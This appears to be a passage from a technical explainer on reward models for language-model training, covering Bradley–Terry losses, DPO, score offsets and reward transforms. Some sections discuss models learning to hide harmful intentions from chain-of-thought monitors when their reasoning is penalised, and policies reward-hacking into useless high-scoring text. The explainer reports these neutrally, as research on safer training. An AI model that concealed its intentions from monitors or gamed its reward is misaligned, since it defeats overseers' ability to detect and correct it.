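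The product also depends on the number of steps. Ten steps scored 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, slightly lower than the 0.61 from three steps scored 0.85 each. That is reasonable if the scores are true probabilities, because a longer solution has more chances to fail. *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses the geometric mean, which for k steps is the k-th root of the product. It doesn't penalise length itself, but it still drops sharply when one step scores badly. Products make little sense for models whose scores can be negative, since two bad steps would multiply to a positive number. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the minimum for models with real-valued scores and the product for models that classify steps as right or wrong.

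All these experiments chose among finished responses, but in training the policy can adapt to the method of combining step scores. If Q added three trivial steps that each scored 1, its mean would rise from 0.80 to 0.90, while its minimum and product would stay the same. This favours the minimum or the product for training, although both reward the policy for writing fewer steps.

### Should the scorer receive the hidden reasoning?

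Many policies now write out their reasoning before the final answer, and products often hide this reasoning from users. The developer has to decide whether to include the reasoning in the text sent to the scorer.

The main argument for including the reasoning in the scorer's input is that a correct answer can rest on faulty reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues checked solutions with correct answers by hand, a substantial share contained errors in the steps, and the share was larger on harder problems. Sound reasoning can also be followed by a wrong answer. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes cases where the reasoning had found enough evidence to answer, but the final response claimed there was none. A scorer that receives only the answer can't detect either problem. That paper's remedy was an extra reward for reasoning that supports the final decision.

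Reasoning is hard to score fairly because it contains guesses that the policy later corrects. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained policies to make fewer false claims and compared three inputs for the judge model: the full reasoning, the final answer alone, and the policy's own summary of its reasoning. Scoring the full reasoning took a lot of compute. It improved results on questions about a supplied document but worsened them on open-ended questions, possibly because the judge treated abandoned guesses as false claims.

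Wang and colleagues chose the summary as the best balance, but their results don't clearly favor it over the answer alone. They report the share of long responses with no false claims for two policies on three benchmarks, and scoring only the answer did better in four of the six comparisons.

A more serious objection concerns safety, because developers monitor the reasoning of advanced models for signs of harmful plans. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) warns that penalising specific content in the reasoning gives a model an incentive to hide bad intentions rather than change its behaviour. If so, a scorer that penalises suspicious reasoning could make harmful plans harder to detect.

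This objection applies to training but not to choosing among finished responses, since choosing doesn't change the policy. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) scored the rigour of the reasoning to pick the best of five responses to law-school admission questions. In training, a developer can give the scorer only the final answer and have a separate monitor read the reasoning, as long as the monitor's findings don't affect the reward.

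*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave the reward model for helpfulness only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but gave the one for safety both the reasoning and the summary. Another reward measured the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. It made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

Training still affects the reasoning when the scorer sees only the answer. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when an answer scores well, training also makes the reasoning before it more likely. But the reasoning isn't rewarded for how it looks, since the scorer never sees it.

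Developers who intend to withhold a model's reasoning from the reward function can still expose it by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of its Mythos model's reasoning texts to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Like a wrong template or a misplaced padding token, such an error still produces ordinary-looking scores, so developers need to inspect the exact text that reaches the scorer.

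## Learning scores from human comparisons

A new scalar head has random weights, so its first scores carry no information about quality. Developers usually train it on comparisons, which are simpler for people to give than numeric scores, such as a 6 for response A and a 2 for response D. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then adjusts the network until the chosen response tends to get the higher score.

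### Why people compare instead of rating

Annotators can choose which of two responses they prefer without using a rating scale. Whether they rate a response 5 or 6 out of 7 depends on what they take a 5 to mean, which can drift over a day's work and may differ between annotators.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought this method into deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent both the policy and the reward. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. A contractor watched two clips of one or two seconds each and chose the better one, marked them as equal, or declined to compare them. Each answer typically took three to five seconds. On eight robotics tasks, 700 answers were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 900 answers, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task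 for which no reward function existed.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested whether a network learns more easily from comparisons or scores, using a program that answered from the true reward in place of people. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the true rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither consistently worked better. The program never contradicted itself, so this test didn't measure the effect of human inconsistency, which was the main reason for using comparisons.

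Lambert's *Preference Data* describes training on relative judgements as common practice, with ratings often used as extra information. Many annotators answer on a graded scale, such as five points from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers often keep only the winner. Lambert also points out that the winner need not be a good response. If an annotator compares the rambling C with the false D, one wins, and the record doesn't show that both were poor.

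### Where ratings do well

Unlike a comparison, ratings can show that both responses were poor, so giving them up loses information. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to rate responses from 1 to 7 and, independently, to compare the same responses in pairs, with ties allowed. They then converted each pair of ratings into a comparison. On 500 pairs, the converted ratings differed from the direct comparisons about 60% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was about as inconsistent as the people.

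The figure overstates how much the two methods conflict, because in 45% of the pairs one method produced a tie and the other a winner. They picked opposite winners in only 14%. Some of the inconsistency would have appeared with comparisons alone, since one annotator's comparison matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. Still, when both methods picked a winner, they picked different ones in about a third of cases.

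Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses from a small language model, and people judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared responses, the win rate was 33.9% for random picks, 39.2% for the ratings-trained model's picks and 45.1% for the comparison-trained model's picks. When the judges rated responses instead, the comparison-trained model lost its lead. It improved on the win rate of random picks by 4.3 points, while the ratings-trained model improved on it by 5.0.

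A fairer comparison needs good ratings and good preference judgments on the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for NVIDIA in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated two responses on five-point scales, then stated which was better and by how much, with no option for an ordinary tie. After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

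| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, using only the winner | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

Training on ratings worked about as well as the best method of training on comparisons alone, even though the test consists of comparisons. Training on both worked best, presumably because the two kinds of data contain different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

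The annotators saw both responses while rating, which may have helped them keep the two ratings consistent. In Bansal and colleagues' study, annotators rated each response in isolation and had no second response to compare it with. Wang and colleagues also report that, in their early experiments, comparisons derived from ratings gave weaker results than comparisons collected directly.

Ratings have another advantage over comparisons outside reinforcement learning. A model trained on helpfulness ratings returns scores that mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer cleaning a dataset can discard everything that scores below 3. A model trained on comparisons can pick the best of ten responses to a prompt, but its scores have no fixed meaning.

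### From a choice to a loss

To learn from comparisons, the training program needs a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the current scores fit the annotators' choices. The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item i a positive strength p_i and sets

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

So an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Lambert derives the loss from this formula.

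A network's output can be negative, whereas a strength cannot. The first step therefore writes each strength as an exponential, p_i = e^(r_i), where r_i is the network's score:

P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_i) gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change the probability, and the zero point is arbitrary.

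Next comes the principle of maximum likelihood, which is to choose the network's parameters so that the annotators' actual choices become as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. Each pair then contributes

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

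Suppose the network scores response A one point above response B. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is then σ(1) = 0.731. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the annotator chose B, the chosen response scored one point below the rejected one, so its predicted probability is σ(−1) = 0.269 and the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313.

How much a comparison changes the scores depends on the slope of the loss, whose size is one minus the probability the network assigned to the annotator's choice. In the example, this is 0.269 if the annotator chose the response with the higher score and 0.731 if they chose the other, so the second case has almost three times the effect. A pair has little effect when the network already scores the chosen response much higher.

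Suppose four annotators compare A with B, and three choose A. The average loss is smallest when the predicted probability that A is preferred equals A's share of the votes, so σ(gap) = 3/4. The gap is then the logarithm of the odds, ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

| Gap between A and B | Predicted chance that A wins | Average loss, three of four votes for A | Average loss, all four votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
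| 1 | 0.731 | 0.563 | 0.313 |
| 1.10 | 0.750 | 0.562 | 0.288 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.627 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1.018 | 0.018 |

### What keeps the gaps finite

When votes are unanimous, there is no best gap, because a larger gap always gives a lower loss. The last column shows this, falling towards zero as the gap grows. Votes are normally unanimous because a typical dataset has only one per pair.

In practice, several things stop the gap from growing without limit. The main one is probably that the network scores every response with the same weights, so training can't raise only A's score. Any change that favours short, plain explanations also raises the scores of other short, plain texts, including some that lost their comparisons.

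Developers also stop training early, most commonly after a single pass over the data, according to Lambert. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes the same choice, made after longer training led to overfitting in earlier experiments. The slope of the loss shrinks as the gap between two scores grows, so a single pass leaves little time for training to push the scores of an easy pair very far apart.

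A penalty on large weights limits the gaps more directly. Christiano and colleagues adjusted this penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Lambert reports that most reward models for language add no such penalty to the basic loss.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability then becomes 0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.05, which can't exceed 0.95. This limits how much a mistaken vote can add to the loss. At a gap of 10, one vote the wrong way adds about 10 to the plain loss but only about 3 to this one. The gap itself still has no limit, since a larger gap always brings the probability closer to 0.95.

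### Scoring one response alone

During reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score a new response without another response to compare it with. The original Bradley–Terry method cannot do this because it estimates a separate strength for each competitor from many matches, as in a sports league.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts the Bradley-Terry model's use in a public chatbot contest with its use in training reward models. The contest had 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average. In a reward model's training data, each response typically appears in only one comparison. If a separate strength were fitted for every response, the winner's estimate would grow without limit, and there would be no way to estimate the strength of a response that had never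 been compared.

Springall proposed in 1973 that a competitor's score should be a weighted sum of its features, such as a sports team's players or budget. Once the weights are fitted to comparison results, they can be used to score any competitor whose features are known, including a new team.

A reward model works the same way but uses a neural network instead of the weighted sum. During training, the program scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, using the same network weights, then subtracts one score from the other. After training, it runs the network once to score a response, without the subtraction.

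This step assumes that the quality of a response doesn't depend on its opponent. Sun and colleagues spell out a set of assumptions about annotators that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula:

- Every response to a prompt has a fixed true quality.
- An annotator adds a personal bias to the quality of each response and chooses the response with the higher total.
- The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution.

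The third assumption matters least, because replacing it with a normal distribution gives Thurstone's older model, which makes very similar predictions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a more general probabilistic reward model.

The first is much stronger. If A beats B in three votes out of four, and B beats C in three out of four, each gap in score is ln 3. The gap between A and C must then be 2 × ln 3, so the model predicts that A beats C nine times in ten, although nobody has compared them. Real preferences may not add up like this. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes, perhaps because annotators notice a different quality in each pairing. The gaps from A to B, B to C and C to A must sum to zero, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of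 winning in every pairing.

The network also has to generalise to texts nobody has compared. Sun and colleagues prove that this can work in principle. The learned gaps approach the true ones if there are enough comparisons, the true quality is sufficiently smooth and the fit is good. Their proof covers small networks whose input is a fixed numerical summary of each text, called an *embedding*. The proof also suggests comparing responses of fairly similar quality, because if A would win 99.9% of the time, the votes contain very little information about whether the gap is 7 or 9.

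### Whether the right order is enough

Bradley–Terry training aims to predict how likely each response is to win a comparison, as well as which one wins. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, a property they call *order consistency*. Any transformation that preserves the order, such as doubling or cubing every score, would leave the best response on top.

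This allows a simpler method. The developer splits up the pairs, labels every winner 1 and every loser 0, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and one response. The classifier's raw output, before conversion to a probability, becomes the score, which reflects the response's chance of beating another chosen at random. The method discards information, since a mediocre response that was compared with a terrible one gets the same label as an excellent response, but it works with almost any classifier, including decision trees.

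Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets. Existing reward models simulated the annotators, and noise in their choices produced error rates from 5% to 38%. Each new reward model was then used to pick the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, regardless of the number of annotations. Bradley–Terry models did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

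That result is surprising because the simulated annotators made their mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so the Bradley–Terry model performed worse even though it was the correct model for the data. Human data are probably fairly noisy too, since Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. However, the reward models in these experiments were small and built on fixed embeddings, so the advantage may not carry over to a full language model that adjusts all its layers.

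The argument for order consistency also depends on how the developer uses the scores. Picking the best of 500 responses requires only their order. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, as the comparison of a steady policy with an erratic one showed. With scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 for responses A to D, GRPO encourages B and leaves C alone. With scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the order is the same, but the advantages are 1.36, 0, −0.34 and −1.02, so GRPO leaves B alone and discourages C.

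Sun and colleagues also question whether annotators should compare only responses to the same prompt. Two responses from the same policy are often similar in quality, which makes annotators' choices unreliable. In one of their calculations, annotators label only 67% of such pairs correctly. Quadrupling the variance in quality relative to the annotators' precision raises the figure to 78%. Comparing responses to different prompts increases the variance in quality, and in the simulations it produced better reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar.

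A simulated annotator can compare any two texts because it has a score for each, but a person may not know whether a good explanation of summer is better than a good limerick. The benefit of such comparisons with human annotators therefore remains unclear.

### Rankings of more than two responses

Annotators spend much of their time reading, and once they have read several responses, they can rank all of them. To collect comparisons faster for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

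At first they shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily: in a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so a single pass uses it for up to eight separate updates. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single batch element. The network scores each of the nine responses once, the program computes the loss for all 36 pairs from those scores, and the weights change once. This took less computation and gave much better accuracy on new comparisons.

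The loss for a prompt is the average over its pairs, so a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four. If responses A, B, C and D score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the labeller ranked them in that order from best to worst, the six losses range from 0.403 for A against D to 0.644 for B against C, with an average of 0.531. If all four scores were equal, the average would be 0.693.

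The trained reward model predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data it had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. Both figures are close to the 73% rate at which the labellers agreed with one another.

Averaging over pairs treats the six comparisons as if they were separate judgements, although A's win over C already follows from its win over B and B's win over C. The *Plackett–Luce model* avoids this by giving a probability to the ranking as a whole. It builds on a rule by the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which people choose an option from a set with a probability proportional to its strength. The model applies the rule repeatedly. The annotator picks the best of the four responses, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two:

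P(A, B, C, D) = p_A / (p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D) × p_B / (p_B + p_C + p_D) × p_C / (p_C + p_D)

With strengths p = e^r and the same four scores, the factors are 0.327, 0.398 and 0.599. Their product is 0.078, compared with 1/24, or about 0.042, if every order were equally likely. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability, here 2.55. With only two responses, the single factor is the Bradley–Terry formula.

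The Plackett–Luce model assumes that annotators pick the best response first, then the best of those remaining, and so on. An annotator who instead removed the worst response first, then the next worst, would produce rankings with slightly different probabilities, even if each response's strength stayed the same. The pairwise loss doesn't depend on the order in which annotators made their choices.

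*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes another way to obtain short rankings. Meta's annotators chose between two responses and sometimes improved the winner by editing it or prompting the model to revise it. The edited version ranks above the chosen one, which ranks above the rejected one.

### Using the strength of a preference

The basic loss treats a narrow win and a decisive one alike. For *Llama 2*, annotators also recorded how much better the winner was, on four levels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". The training program turned each level into a *margin* m, larger for clearer wins, and subtracted it inside the loss:

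loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

With a margin of 1, a score gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.693 instead of 0.313, so the network has to separate the two responses further to reach the same loss. According to *Llama 2*, the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference. Those pairs are also the easiest to judge, and the finished model picked the right response in 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs from Meta's helpfulness tests but in only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones.

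The margin makes the scores harder to interpret, because the gap between them no longer equals the logarithm of the odds. If three out of four annotators choose A and every vote has a margin of 1, the best-fitting gap rises from 1.10 to 1.78, which would overstate how often annotators choose A.

For Llama 3, Meta removed the margin because its benefit had shrunk as the data grew. Meta still used the graded answers to filter the data, training only on pairs in which the winner was "better" or "significantly better" and discarding pairs with similar responses.

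*HelpSteer2-Preference* points the same way. With 70-billion-parameter models trained from the same starting point, the margin loss and the plain loss both reached 91.5%. Wang and colleagues did better by moving the strength of the preference outside the logarithm:

loss = −m · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here the preference strength m is 1, 2 or 3. A pair with a strength of 3 counts as if it appeared three times in the data, but its two scores don't have to differ by any particular amount. This is the weighted version in the table above, which scored 92.7%.

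Margins are still used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls them a common extension and gives the formula with one fixed margin for all pairs. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which trained reward models for role-playing chatbots, instead computes the margin from the model's own predictions. The margin is larger when the chosen text is easier for the model to predict than the rejected text, so graded answers aren't needed. The resulting reward model beat a plain Bradley–Terry model by 13% at ranking responses, but it also learned from extra data that the model had selected and rewritten, so the gain can't be credited to the margin alone.

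### Training the policy on comparisons directly

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the policy and needs no separate reward model. It scores a response as β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), the same quantity that the KL penalty deducts for a single response. The loss is −log σ(chosen score − rejected score), so training makes the chosen response relatively more likely. The formula follows from the RLHF objective with the KL penalty. For the policy that maximises this objective, the reward equals the DPO score plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels in the subtraction. Developers can use the same comparisons to train a reward model and to run DPO, as Meta did for Llama 3, although it used only the latest batches for DPO. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so developers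 don't have to generate and score new ones, but this may also limit it. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model with DPO and with two reinforcement learning algorithms that used their best reward model. They tested it on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model compares responses to difficult prompts. The model scored 55.7 before this training, 52.9 after the best DPO variant, 58.6 after PPO and 85.0 after a simpler algorithm called REINFORCE.

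## The scale of the score and its adjustment before training

A reward model trained on comparisons might give a score of 2 to both a clear explanation of summer and a clumsy limerick written for another prompt, but equal scores don't mean the texts are equally good. Annotators compared each text only with other responses to the same prompt, so the data don't establish how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another.

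### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding the same number to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, and the number can even differ from prompt to prompt. Take any amount C(x) that depends on the prompt alone and add it to all the scores:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

For a pair of responses to prompt x, the difference is then

[r(x, y_chosen) + C(x)] − [r(x, y_rejected) + C(x)] = r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)

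The loss on every pair stays the same even if C(x) is 5 for the question about summer and −3 for the limerick. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls the Bradley–Terry model underdetermined, meaning that many reward models fit the comparisons equally well.

If a response scores 2, σ(2) = 0.88 is the predicted chance that it beats another response to the same prompt that scores 0. It is not the probability that the response is good, because the location of 0 is arbitrary. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a model trained on single responses that people labelled good or bad, where σ(score) does estimate the probability that a response is good.

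Training can't set C(x) freely for every prompt, because all prompts share the same network weights, but the offsets still vary a great deal. Huang and colleagues trained each reward model with four random seeds. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation between seeds was only 0.3 percentage points for accuracy, but 2.4 points for the average score. The typical spread of scores within one model was smaller, at about 1.4 points.

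### Which algorithms the offset affects

The offset cancels when an algorithm compares responses to the same prompt. In GRPO, the group's mean score contains the same C(x) as each individual score, so subtracting the mean removes it. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a simpler algorithm, subtracts the mean score of the other responses in the group, which also removes it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the two subtractions give the same result up to a constant factor.

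Score offsets between prompts affect PPO more because a batch mixes many prompts, often with one response each, and a value network has to predict the expected reward for each prompt. Suppose the responses about summer score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, while four limericks of matching quality score 3.9, 3.7, 3.6 and 3.2 because of an offset of 3. Early in training, the value network might predict the overall average, 2.1, for both prompts. Response A, the best of the summer responses, then has an advantage of −1.2, while the worst limerick has an advantage of +1.1.

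The prompt-dependent term C(x) adds noise to training without changing its goal. The policy can't choose its prompts, so C(x) adds the same amount to the expected reward whatever the policy does, and its effects on the update cancel on average. The value network can learn C(x) from the prompt, but until it does, part of each update depends on which prompt the response came from.

Offsets cause a different problem for calculations that treat high and low scores differently, such as a fixed ceiling or a sigmoid. A ceiling of 5 might affect only excellent responses to one prompt but all the responses to another. Offsets can also distort the result of combining several reward models. If one of three models scores all responses to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do, the minimum of the three will nearly always be that model's score.

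### The score and the KL penalty in a PPO update

A reward model returns one number per response, but PPO needs a reward at every token. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, write the per-token reward as follows, where R is the response's reward after any transformation, T is the position of its last token, and y_<t stands for the tokens before position t:

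r_t = −β · log(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)) for t < T

r_T = R − β · log(π(y_T | x, y_<T) / π_ref(y_T | x, y_<T))

Every token's reward includes a KL deduction, but only the last token's also includes the reward model's score, R. In one response that Huang and colleagues logged, a score of 4.50 is added at the end marker, and every other token's reward is just its KL deduction.

Since PPO adds these quantities together, the scale of the score matters. Multiplying every score by k changes the objective to

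k · r − β · KL = k · (r − (β/k) · KL)

Doubling the scores therefore has the same effect as halving β on the policy that maximises the objective. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r/β), so the effect can be large. With β at 0.1, A's lead of 0.2 over B multiplies the odds of A against B by e², or about 7.4. If the scores double, the factor becomes e⁴, or about 55.

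A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the scores. Ouyang and colleagues got their best results with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor results at 0 and 2. A developer who copies 0.02 but uses a reward model whose scores are five times as spread out in effect applies a fifth of the penalty.

In GRPO, multiplying every reward score by a positive constant k doesn't change the balance between the reward and the KL term, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels k before the KL term enters the objective. Without that division, k changes the balance.

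### Shifting scores to a chosen zero

One simple correction sets the zero point using texts of known origin. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted their reward model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − mean of r(x_i, y_i^ref) over the dataset

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the reward model's scores before reinforcement learning so that texts written by their labellers had a mean score of zero. In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, the program computes the mean score once and stores it in the bias b of the scalar head.

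The shift makes fixed constants interpretable. For example, a penalty of −1 for a missing end marker now puts a summary one point below the average human-written one. But the shift is the same for all prompts, so differences in C(x) between prompts remain. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) also used this shift, and reports that it makes rewards slightly easier to compare across runs and probably helps optimisation only a little "(if at all)".

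A year before Stiennon and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) fixed both the zero point and the scale by normalising the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over responses from the reference model. This kept β's effect steady when the researchers retrained the reward model.

To remove C(x), the program has to subtract something that contains it. One option is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, or the average over several:

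R(x, y) = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

Another is to limit the offsets while the reward model is learning. Eisenstein and colleagues add a term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + η · (r_chosen + r_rejected)²

Here η is a small positive number. Scores of 5 and 4 have the same gap as scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so the first term is 0.313 for both pairs. With η at 0.01, the second term is 0.81 for the first pair and 0 for the second. Eisenstein and colleagues needed the second term because they took the median and other summaries of the scores from five reward models, which makes sense only if the models share a zero point.

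Even so, centred scores don't measure quality on an absolute scale. If annotators compared two excellent answers under one prompt and two terrible ones under another, the centring term pulls the scores of both pairs towards zero. A score of 1 then means that a response is better than those people compared for the same prompt, however good those were.

### Whitening and clipping

Whitening rescales the rewards in a batch by their mean m and standard deviation s:

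R_i = (r_i − m) / s

Huang and colleagues describe an optional version for PPO that adds m back afterwards, so only the spread changes. For the four summer scores, full whitening gives the same values as the GRPO advantages calculated earlier. Adding back the mean of 0.6 gives 1.78, 0.99, 0.6 and −0.97. A likely reason for keeping the mean is that PPO has a reward at every token, so subtracting a constant from each would change the total in proportion to the response's length and favour short or long responses.

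Whitening the scores before subtracting the KL penalty changes the balance between the two, while whitening the per-token rewards after the subtraction scales both by the same factor. Neither order removes C(x), because m is computed from the whole batch.

Clipping sets any score beyond a chosen limit to that limit. Fu and colleagues tested it alongside several other transformations by training a small model, Gemma2-2B, with PPO. A judge model then compared the trained policy's responses with those of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The table gives the trained policy's length-adjusted win rates after one pass over the data, where 50% means no improvement over the earlier policy. μ, s, r_min and r_max are running statistics, updated during training.

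| Transformation | Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | r | 0.1% |
| Standardising | (r − μ) / s | 0.03% |
| Clipping | r, limited to μ − s and μ + s | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref), with a high reference score | 47.6% |
| Min-max | (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min) | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | σ(r − r_ref), averaged over ten references | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because μ rises with the policy's scores and raises the clipping ceiling. A fixed ceiling did help in a separate test by Fu and colleagues, as did raising β from 0.01 to 0.1.

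The main test was harsh, as the near-zero win rates show. With no transformation, the policy learned to write useless texts that scored highly, an extreme case of over-optimisation. Fu and colleagues had set β to just 0.005, so the table partly measures how well each transformation makes up for a weak KL penalty.

### Sigmoid transforms

A raw Bradley–Terry score has no upper limit, so it keeps rewarding improvements to responses that are already good. Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses that beat a reference response with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. A reader would hardly notice the difference, but the scores differ by 2.3. With β at 1, training on raw scores therefore makes the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's about ten times what it was under the reference model.

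Wang and colleagues derive a remedy by first stating what the policy should do. It should write as the reference model does, but favour responses that are good:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

The policy that maximises a reward u with a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(u/β). The two expressions match if u is the logarithm of P(good | x, y). If "good" means better than a reference response, the Bradley–Terry model supplies this probability, and the reward becomes

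u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

In the example, the second response now becomes only 1.01 times as likely relative to the first. The subtraction is also needed to remove C(x), an arbitrary offset that would otherwise affect the sigmoid's output. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set r_ref(x) to an estimate of the 85th percentile of 64 scored responses from the reference model. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal.

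The logarithm also changes the effect of adding rewards for separate qualities. Suppose one response has a probability of 0.9 of beating the references on helpfulness and the same probability on harmlessness, while another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Measured relative to the references, each response's raw scores add up to about 4.4, so the second response's high harmlessness score fully offsets its low helpfulness score. Adding the transformed rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, and so favours the more balanced response. The product is the probability that a response beats the references on both qualities, if the two judgements are independent given the prompt and response.

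Fu and colleagues drop the logarithm and call their method *preference as reward*:

R(x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

The reward is the reward model's own estimate of the chance that the response beats the reference. The two transforms treat good responses similarly but bad ones very differently:

| Score minus reference score | log σ | σ |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3.05 | 0.05 |
| −1 | −1.31 | 0.27 |
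| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.31 | 0.73 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5 | −0.01 | 0.99 |

When a response scores far below the reference, the log-sigmoid falls by almost one point for each further point the score drops, while the sigmoid is nearly flat. The log-sigmoid therefore gives the policy a stronger incentive to improve its worst responses, but its rewards have no lower limit. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should have limits because PPO trains its value network by minimising squared errors, which is hard when rewards are very large. They also prove an upper limit on the variance of the discounted rewards, but with their discount factor of 0.999 this limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much.

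The experimental evidence is better. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten, but a sigmoid without a reference did much worse. The reward model's predicted chance of winning tracked a judge model's verdicts up to about 0.8 but was unreliable above that, which supports flattening the reward near the top.

The log-sigmoid's poor result in Fu and colleagues' table conflicts with Wang and colleagues' experiments, where it beat raw scores across a range of KL penalties. The weak penalty in Fu and colleagues' later test may explain the difference. They also concede that their method does little to improve the best policy reached during training. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

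### Scoring by rank among reference responses

A more drastic correction discards the score's scale altogether. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, replace each score with the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that it beats, with ties counting half:

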